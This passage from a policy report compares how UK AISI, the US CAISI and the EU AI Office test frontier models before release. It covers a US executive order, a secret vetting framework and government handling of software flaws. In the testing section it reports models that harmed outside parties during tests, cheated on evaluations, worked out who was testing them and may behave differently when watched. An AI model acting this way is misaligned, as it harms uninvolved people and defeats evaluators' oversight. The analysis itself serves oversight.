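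These samples are small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower and the wide gap in average steps between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are better evidence of improvement, but there were too few tests to show exactly how large an advance Mythos Preview was.

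### The risk in deep access

In July 2026 the same generous conditions caused a serious incident. UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the models connected to the open internet, because a human attacker would have that access too. In ten runs, models acted against real people and organisations outside the test.

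AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. The investigation found no resulting harm.

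The test's design was partly to blame. In some runs, the model inferred from a faulty task description that it could not succeed without going outside the exercise. But it also misbehaved in other runs with correct instructions. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It also had no system built to monitor the tests as they ran. It has since promised one, along with tighter network controls and checks that every task has a legitimate solution.

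A testing body that receives model versions with reduced safeguards therefore needs security at least as good as the developer's. In this case, the last line of defence was a volunteer or employee of an unrelated software project who had not agreed to be involved.

Developers can also reduce access that depends on their consent. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI until after release. eWeek reported that only selected American organisations could use the model through Anthropic's trusted-access programmes, and that UK AISI would receive it later. UK AISI had no legal power to insist on earlier access. Testing after release can still find problems, but the developer can no longer fix them before the first customers use the model.

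### What EU law adds

By contrast, the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Axios in June that "the main tool from our side is legislation". That legislation is the AI Act, which gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, powers over developers of general-purpose models.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

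Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself when the information it has obtained is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is roughly a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

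After testing a model, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. Developers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

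On paper, these powers go much further than anything CAISI or UK AISI has, but they are less useful for seeing a model before release than they appear. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. However, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once it has used, or knows it will use, enough computing power in training for the law to presume a systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore learn that a model is coming without being able to test it.

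A voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the Act, fills part of the gap. Developers that sign it promise to assess serious risks before release and to report on them to the AI Office. Under the code, testers should receive "appropriate access", but the code does not define the phrase. A developer might take it to mean the same service that customers use, with every filter in place. A tester that works the way UK AISI does would expect a version with reduced safeguards and details of how the filters work. The same test could lead to opposite conclusions under these two kinds of access, because filters can block answers the model would otherwise give.

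### Why developers are wary of a tester that regulates them

RUSI found that developers hesitate to open their models to the AI Office. This makes sense because the most useful things a developer can show a tester are unfinished or broken. Anthropic gave government researchers early safeguards to try to defeat, and every success helped the company. If it gave the same safeguards to the AI Office, a success might also lead to a case against the company.

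A cautious company would then let its lawyers decide what to hand over. It would answer the request accurately and completely, since misleading answers can lead to a fine, but would have little reason to volunteer more. The regulator would receive documents that had passed through several layers of review, while UK AISI's testers could ask an engineer why a filter had failed. Confidentiality rules do not remove the developer's worry about what the regulator itself will do with the information.

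Regulators have a good argument for legal powers. A tester without them sees only what developers choose to show it, and developers can change their minds, as UK AISI found with Mythos 5.1. Voluntary access also works best with companies that already take testing seriously. A reckless developer has the most to hide and can decline. A legal power to demand access is worth having for such developers, even if it makes conversations more guarded.

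The American separation between tester and regulator is also incomplete. CAISI regulates nobody, but the Commerce Department expects it to collaborate with the department's other bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls. In June, the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. A developer worried about how the AI Office might use test results has some reason to ask who receives CAISI's results.

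As well as testing models, CAISI must represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is also the industry's main point of contact in the government. These roles may make developers more willing to trust CAISI, but they might also make outsiders doubt that it will be tough on developers.

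UK AISI comes closest to being only a tester. It can advise ministers and embarrass a company by publishing a result, but it cannot fine anyone. This limit on its powers probably explains much of the depth of its access, and it also explains why companies could withdraw that access.

| | CAISI (US) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary cooperation with developers | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101, plus a voluntary code |
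| Timing | Before and after release | Before and after release, sometimes at several stages of development | Mainly after a model reaches the EU market |
| Depth | Often reduced-safeguard versions; classified testing possible | Non-public tools and safeguard details; filters off for some tests | Documents, technical access to the model and source code, on formal request |
| Publication | Recent reports on named models mostly cover Chinese systems | Detailed results for several frontier models, including Mythos Preview | Powers set out in public law; confidentiality rules for developers' information |
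| Consequences | Advice to the developer; no veto | Advice to the developer; no veto | Can require changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |

### What testing before release cannot establish

A good test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much worse at proving that the model isn't. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, there is about a 60% chance that it will fail ten times in a row, and testers may well conclude that it can't carry out the attack. An attacker who lets the same model try a hundred times has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

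The amount of computing a tester allows has a similar effect. UK AISI limits each test by tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It ran the cyber ranges with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. The institute expects the model would have done better with more. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can choose to use more tokens than the test allowed.

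To estimate long-term progress, the institute uses a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens, so it can compare new models with old ones. It estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months (growing roughly threefold a year), and in February 2026 every 4.7 months (nearly sixfold a year). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

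Nobody could say by how much, because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low limit. A test that a model passes completely can show only that the model is at least as capable as the test requires. The institute is building harder tests, but these take time to design, and experts have to work through long tasks themselves to measure how long they take a human.

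The ranges also had no defenders watching the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had a way in. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, which is the more important question for a bank assessing its risk.

Even a model's success in a test can mislead testers. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats reaches the goal without using the skill being tested, so its score can overstate that skill. Models may also notice that they are being tested. In an earlier experiment, the institute put an AI agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent identified the organisation by name and worked out who one of the human operators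 was. A model that can do this could in principle behave better during tests than it would elsewhere.

The version that testers examine may not be the one that the public gets. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints had the same name, but only the newer one could finish Cooling Tower. The developer may also add or loosen filters after the test, and users may connect the model to tools that the testers never tried. This is partly why CAISI and UK AISI continue testing after release. If testers later find something worse, the developer can still tighten the filters or withdraw the model, unless its weights are already public.

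## How does the US order of June 2026 arrange early access?

CAISI's agreements let one office test models to measure them. Executive Order 14409 created a second form of access to the same companies, run by the Treasury and the security agencies, and tied it to an effort to repair the country's computer systems. Section 2 of the order covers the repairs, and Section 3 covers the models.

### Section 2: defending existing systems

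Section 2 mostly sets deadlines. The Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) and the committee responsible for national security systems each had 30 days to make cyber defence a priority. The order requires only that they take "appropriate and expeditious action". CISA also had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and expand federal programmes that supply AI tools for defence.

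CISA must also help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. Small organisations can therefore get covered models under the order, but CISA has no power under it to make a developer supply them. A small hospital would probably also need a supplier or security firm to use the model on its behalf.

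The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves it unclear how agencies will pay for the extra tools and services. Budget officials had to look for existing grants that could go to people developing AI vulnerability detection. Those grants would pay for finding more flaws, but the Glasswing figures suggest that the shortage is in checking and fixing them. A hiring clause addresses that shortage more directly, because it widens a federal recruitment scheme for security specialists.

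### Gold Eagle

Section 2 also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, which take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep several teams from scanning the same software, confirm the flaws that teams find, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

A case from 2021 shows why someone might want this. Attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in many commercial programs. Few software companies had documented which free components they used, so CISA and private firms spent months finding and fixing the affected products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

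The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, started on 14 July, 12 days after its deadline. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. CyberScoop reports that the Treasury manages it and that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives reports of flaws found with AI. Officials said they would use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws. The law firm K&L Gates says in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that Gold Eagle does not change the testing of new models under Section 3. The firm also expects Gold Eagle to emphasise financial institutions early on.

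Gold Eagle would probably be most useful if it merged duplicate reports and removed false alarms before they reached open-source maintainers, who already have more reports than they can handle. This would speed up repairs even if Gold Eagle found no new flaws. But it cannot order a company to fix anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. Experts interviewed by Geller in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

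Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions that the Gold Eagle announcement left open, including who takes part, how officials choose the software to test and whether anyone promises to write or install patches. It also asks how long findings stay inside the group, and whether a software company in the programme may warn customers outside it. For example, a water utility outside Gold Eagle might hear about a flaw weeks after a participating utility that runs the same program.

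A 2015 law provides the core legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. In July, the law firm K&L Gates warned that Congress had authorised these protections only until 30 September 2026. The Treasury had not specifically asked for money in the 2027 budget to run the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### One model's path through Section 3

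Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to build a classified test of hacking ability and design a voluntary scheme based on it. Suppose an American company is finishing a model called Larch, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. The company plans to give Larch to selected banks and software suppliers on 1 March 2027, and to the public later.

The company can first ask the government whether Larch is a covered frontier model, but it is not required to. The order does not specify which office to contact, how complete Larch should be or how soon the government must answer. It is also unclear whether the NSA could designate Larch if the company never asked. The agency could hardly test a model it had no access to, so it might have to wait until Larch was on sale.

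If the company asks, officials run the classified test. The order does not entitle the company to know which tasks the test includes or what score makes a model covered, although officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order is also unclear about who decides. The three agencies develop the test and "determine the threshold", but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. The director might therefore set the threshold, rule on each model, or do both.

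The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as having one official both set the standard and apply it. It objects to this arrangement and to the lack of outside experts in a position to catch errors. The officials the director consults all work for the same administration. The order also states that it creates no enforceable rights, so it doesn't help a company that thinks the NSA has scored its model wrongly.

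If Larch is covered, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release Larch to "other trusted partners". For a partner release on 1 March, government access could begin on 30 January at the earliest. The order requires no gap between the partner release and the public one. If the company sells Larch to everyone on 2 March, officials who got access on 30 January will have had it about a month before the public. If the company waits until September, they could have it for more than seven months before the public, provided the company lets them keep using the model, which the order does not address.

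The order does not define "access" either, so the company could offer anything from a filtered account on its own service to an unfiltered copy on a government network. If officials discovered on the 29th day that Larch could break into a bank's network, the order would not require them to tell the company, or require the company to act.

While officials have the model, they must follow "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the content of each requirement to the framework. A rule on use, for example, could limit officials to testing Larch or let them use it in their own work. The Congressional Research Service says that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. It also expects developers to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained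 a model, and what happened when their own testers tried to make it misbehave.

The company and the government also choose the trusted partners together. Under the order, the partners are meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but there are no criteria for choosing them. If officials prefer a regional electricity company and the developer prefers its largest customer, both can cite this purpose to support their choice.

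On 1 March the company can go ahead with its release whatever officials think of Larch. Under Section 3(c), nobody may read Section 3 to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. For example, ten days after the signing, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Secretary.

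The company can also decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the scheme could miss dangerous models: companies may not take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

### From 90 days to 30

In May, Axios obtained a description of an earlier draft of the order, which set out a voluntary scheme in which developers would share models with the government at least 90 days before public release and also give certain infrastructure providers access. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* later called the 90-day review mandatory, but Axios's account dates from the time of the draft, and a second source confirmed it. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* describes the final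 30 days as a compromise with technology companies, which had wanted 14.

The cut from 90 days to 30 is hard to measure because the two periods end at different events. According to Axios, the draft set a minimum of 90 days before public release, while the signed order sets a maximum of 30 days before trusted partners get the model. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another 60 would still give the government access 90 days before public release. But the signed order does not call for those 60 days, and a developer that gave the government a single day would also be within its terms.

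The White House seemed close to issuing the order in May, then abruptly pulled back. According to Free Malaysia Today, citing Politico and other media, David Sacks had phoned the president to argue that the order would hold back American developers and help China catch up. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. His call surprised White House staff, who had thought he supported the order.

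When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required companies to share safety test results with the government. Some tasks in the new order resemble tasks in Biden's, as the Congressional Research Service notes, although the new order is mainly about cybersecurity. Trump's administration had promised to remove rules but was now asking companies for access to their unreleased models, and it had to find a version of the order that its own supporters would accept.

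When Trump signed the order on 2 June, Google's head of public affairs, Kent Walker, welcomed it as an "important step forward". Anthony Aguirre, who leads the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, also approved but wanted the government to have the power to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

### A framework nobody could photograph

The order left the details to a framework, which the administration finished by its deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies went to the White House to review the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part in the process would learn its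 contents.

Even the companies do not seem to have a copy of the final document. They had seen a draft and sent back changes, but at the August meeting the White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version. Axios found that participants were essentially relying on memory. This is awkward for a voluntary arrangement, because if an official later wants to pass a model to another agency, the developer cannot look up whether it agreed to that.

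Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source said in September that the government was in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making such a model.

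That definition does not quite match the order, whose threshold depends on a test of hacking ability. A specialised model could meet that threshold while being less capable than the leading models in most other ways. The order would seem to cover such a model, but the framework might not. Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

The framework exempts open models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios adds that the framework should not restrict open models once their developers have released them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the exemption puts the models that worry Washington most, from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek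 and Moonshot AI, outside the framework. A voluntary American scheme was unlikely to get those companies' models before release anyway. The exemption matters more for American open models, whose developers might have agreed to a review before a release they cannot undo.

The reported rules on secure storage and access logs are stricter than the order's general wording. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but did not make clear whose employees it meant. If the rule covers government staff, it protects the developer's secrets. Nolan reads it as covering the developer's own staff. That would be a much bigger demand, because a company that uses its newest model to write code might have to stop doing so for a month while officials examined the model.

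One reason for such a rule would be that an unreleased model can already do damage. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a security test. According to Nolan, the incident partly involved an unreleased model. A review that covers only what happens after release would miss such accidents. But restricting how a company uses its own model goes well beyond examining the model, even if the company has agreed.

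The White House also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes sense for testing, because an early version may behave differently from the one customers get. But officials will then report any problem just as the company is preparing to launch, when a major repair is most expensive.

In September, Axios reported that the framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release. The break-in at Hugging Face had made the need for one obvious, and OpenAI had since released Astra, its first model to reach OpenAI's highest category of cybersecurity risk. Congress has passed no law on reporting such incidents, and state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

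Sources told Axios that they still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model. In August they had said that various officials, not a single office, would do the review. Involving several agencies brings in more expertise, but a developer with a launch date needs to know whose questions it has to answer. A White House official said only that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing.

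### Getting on the list

A bank that receives a model early as a trusted partner can search its own systems for weaknesses before criminals have the same tool, and its staff can learn to use the model before rival banks' staff do. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the programme might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

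Nobody has published criteria for joining. The Federation of American Scientists objects that without them, outsiders cannot assess whether an organisation deserves its place, and it wants NIST to publish criteria based on what organisations do. A small utility can't apply sensibly without knowing what officials are looking for, while a big company with an office in Washington can make enquiries there.

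Foreign partners face more uncertainty. When Axios asked whether allied governments could qualify, the EU declined to comment and the British government did not reply. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...*, asks whether the framework might even prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, the American scheme would reduce early access elsewhere, including for UK AISI. The order presents partner selection as a way to protect infrastructure, but it would then also control which other countries could use early access to protect their own.

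### Should the rules be secret?

The order requires secrecy only for the test of hacking ability. It neither requires nor forbids the White House to publish the framework, so the White House chose to keep it private.

The Next Web reports that the administration has not publicly explained that choice. The best argument for it, also from The Next Web, is that a published framework could show hostile governments and criminals what officials check and what they overlook. That is a good reason to hide the test questions and perhaps the passing score, but not which office runs the review, how long it takes or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, since knowing those things wouldn't help anyone break into a computer.

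A columnist at Semafor gives a less flattering explanation for the secrecy: there is not much to hide yet. The science of evaluating these models is young, and the government may still be working out what to test. This fits the undefined terms and the continuing talks with industry. It also weakens the case for secrecy, because outside researchers could help develop the method.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that the government has a duty to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, which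 rarely agree on technology policy.

The letter warns that the framework contains the "power to deny or restrict access for the general public". The order's text gives officials no such power, but without seeing the framework, outsiders can't check whether companies have agreed to something close to it. In the organisers' announcement, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework Public*, Rocco calls the framework the only federal check on models before deployment. That is an exaggeration, since CAISI was already testing unreleased models under its own agreements.

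Smaller developers have a commercial complaint about the secrecy. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration generally excluded them and open-source companies from its conversations. A company that knows the rules can plan its security and launch date around them, while its competitors have to guess. Many of these smaller companies would not be covered today, so the secrecy does them little harm for now. The harm will be greater if one of them builds a model capable enough to be covered and has to learn in a few weeks what OpenAI and Anthropic have known since August.

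Open-source developers are exempt from review, but Nolan found that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights were also unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The order doesn't mention any certificate of approval, but a hospital administrator comparing two products may not care about the difference between a model that officials have tested and one they have approved.

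Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The published order doesn't support that claim, since a developer can decline the review and can release a model that officials dislike. De facto licensing would come from how officials respond when a developer does either, and a secret framework makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether this is happening.

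Legislators object partly because they are trying to write laws on the same subject. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. She argues that the work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", instead of inside the national security agencies. Moving it would not by itself ensure that the public could see it, because the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, also kept the texts of its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic private.

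In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and its legal basis. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from the pages beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer said the group would continue the case.

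The White House was more open about a later agreement than about the August framework. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball quotes from its text in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The August framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed which models it covers and who has seen it among the open questions.

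## Will a government fix the flaws it finds or keep them for its own use?

An official who tests a powerful model on real software may find a flaw that nobody else knows about. The official's agency can report the flaw to the company or group that maintains the software, which makes everyone who installs the patch safer, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. It cannot do both for long, because a hospital in Ohio and a ministry in Tehran may run the same program and receive the same patch.

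In *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, Schneier argued for patching almost every flaw the government finds. A panel that advised President Obama on surveillance had similarly recommended in 2013 that US policy "generally move to ensure that Zero Days are quickly blocked". Rob Joyce, who coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House in 2017, thought the government should weigh each case. He argued that some flaws can be used against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017).

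How dangerous it is to keep a flaw secret depends on how likely someone else is to find it. If that chance is 5% a year, the flaw has about a 77% chance of staying secret for five years. At 30% a year, it has only a 17% chance. AI presumably raises the yearly chance of discovery, and the PHP case, in which two security firms found the same flaws within a couple of months, is some evidence of this. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the consequence for intelligence agencies, whose secret flaws may not last.

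That makes keeping any single flaw less attractive. But an agency with a strong model can easily replace a flaw it loses, so it might keep more flaws, each for a shorter time.

### Ball's case for trusting companies first

In May 2026, a month before the US order, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball cited this conflict of interest in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* as a reason not to give the state too much control over models like Mythos. Companies that maintain software want to find and fix its flaws, so they will use such models almost entirely for defence. Governments defend networks too, but they also spy and attack. Ball calls them the only "wholly legitimate actors in society" with a reason to find flaws, hide them and exploit them. If alarm about Mythos leads to state control, the model will go to the one lawful user that benefits when some software stays insecure.

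Ball wants the United States government to be good at hacking, but concludes that its role in releasing AI models should be structured, clearly bounded and visible to the public.

The claim is a little too generous to companies. A vendor gains from a secure product, but repairs cost money and a published flaw is embarrassing. People who find flaws customarily set a 90-day limit because some vendors would otherwise delay repairs. Ball also sets aside the contractors that sell hacking services to governments, which are companies too. Still, a slow vendor has no use for the flaw, while an intelligence agency may want it to stay open for years.

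A reader replying to the essay objected that Ball treats every public body as if whoever is in power controls it. The reader wrote that a state institution can be insulated from the executive and from law enforcement, and that UK AISI, which tested Mythos extensively, doesn't seem likely to cause a disaster.

The example of UK AISI partly supports the objection. It belongs to Britain's science and technology ministry, not to an intelligence agency, and it tested Mythos on networks it had built itself. A model can break into a practice network without finding a new flaw in real software, so the test may measure its ability and leave the government with nothing to keep. CAISI is a weaker example, because specialists from other parts of government can join its tests. The US order gave the decisive role to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a body like either of these.

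### EternalBlue

The best-known case of a government keeping a flaw too long also involves the NSA, whose tool EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to The Washington Post, the agency used the tool for more than five years. It reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017.

In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. Attackers turned it into a weapon within weeks, according to Bovell, a technology commentator. In May, malicious software called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, locking computers and displaying a demand for payment. It disrupted about a third of the health trusts in England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

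People draw opposite lessons from this. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck, so the victims were organisations that had not installed it or ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely updated. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, argued for that reason against disclosing every flaw. Schneier's *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* quotes Ledgett asking those who find flaws to disclose them or, if they keep them for national security, to "adequately safeguard them".

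The NSA did not manage that, and it is hard to see how any agency could promise it. An earlier warning would also have given hospitals years to update instead of two months. EternalBlue doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, since nobody outside the government knows what intelligence the tool produced. But it does show that when such a decision goes badly, some of the harm can fall on people who had no say in it, in this case English patients, while the agency has had the benefit of the secret.

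### Ten agencies around a table

The United States already had a procedure for these decisions, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The "equities" are the competing interests of government agencies. The process dates from 2010, but the public knew little about it until the White House published its charter in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links the publication to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leaks.

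The 2017 *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* favors disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable" and overriding interest in using it. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. Other agencies have five working days to object. If the agencies cannot settle a disagreement, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

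Ten departments and agencies sit on the board:

- Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- Justice (including the FBI) and Homeland Security
- State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy
- the White House budget office

The NSA also runs the secretariat, which receives submissions, keeps the records and circulates cases. This is convenient because the agency knows the subject, but it is also the member that probably has the most to gain from keeping flaws.

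On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether the government could get the same result another way. It also considers relations with industry and other countries. The board can choose something between disclosing the flaw and keeping it secret, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing it. If it keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year.

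The exceptions could be large. Agreements with partners and sensitive operations can exempt a flaw from the ordinary process, and the details are in a classified annex. The agency concerned then reports the flaw directly to the board's chair, and the other members learn only the number of such cases.

### Thirty-nine disclosures out of how many?

Congress has since required an annual report with an unclassified part. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered, so about a quarter of the disclosures came after a delay. The number of these flaws that have a patch is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

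Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the government did not reveal how many flaws it found that year and kept. Without that number, it is hard to tell what share it disclosed. The 39 could be nearly nine in ten of the total if agencies kept five, or about one in fourteen if they kept 500.

The only notable outside estimate dates from 2016, when Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, concluded from interviews, public documents and budget figures that the NSA probably held dozens of zero-days. Fortune (2016) reports that most of the audience at a hacker conference had guessed hundreds.

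AI could overwhelm a procedure designed for numbers like these. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by November 2026, about 130 times what the equities process disclosed in a year. If government testers found 5,000 a year, the agencies would have to handle about 20 every working day. They could skip full review of the uncontroversial ones, but someone would still have to judge which those were. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that AI is finding so many flaws that the US government must change how it retains them. Michael Daniel oversaw the equities process at the White House under Obama.

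### China's two-day rule

Ball notes that China, Russia and Iran are not known to have anything like the equities process. Britain has a similar process, which its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, outlined publicly in 2018. China instead requires companies to report flaws to the state.

Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that supplies network products in China must report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also forbid people to pass unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's own supplier. Two days is rarely enough to write a patch, so the ministry will often know about a flaw while every user is still exposed.

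In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered the Log4j flaw and told the volunteers who maintain the software. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the ministry about the flaw quickly enough.

Less is certain about what happens to the reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* found that hackers linked to the Chinese state were using more zero-days, and judged that this "likely" reflected the first full year of the rules. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, and other causes could explain the rise. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry's reports reach other bodies, including a part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.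 This evidence establishes that Chinese spies can see the reports, but it doesn't tie a particular attack to a particular report, which would be very hard to prove from outside.

The American arrangement is milder in that the equities process does not oblige companies to hand over flaws they discover. US agencies use it to decide what to do with flaws they find, buy or hear about. Early access to models could narrow the gap even without such an obligation, because an agency that has the best flaw-finding model before vendors do can discover many of the same flaws itself.

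### The NSA's two jobs

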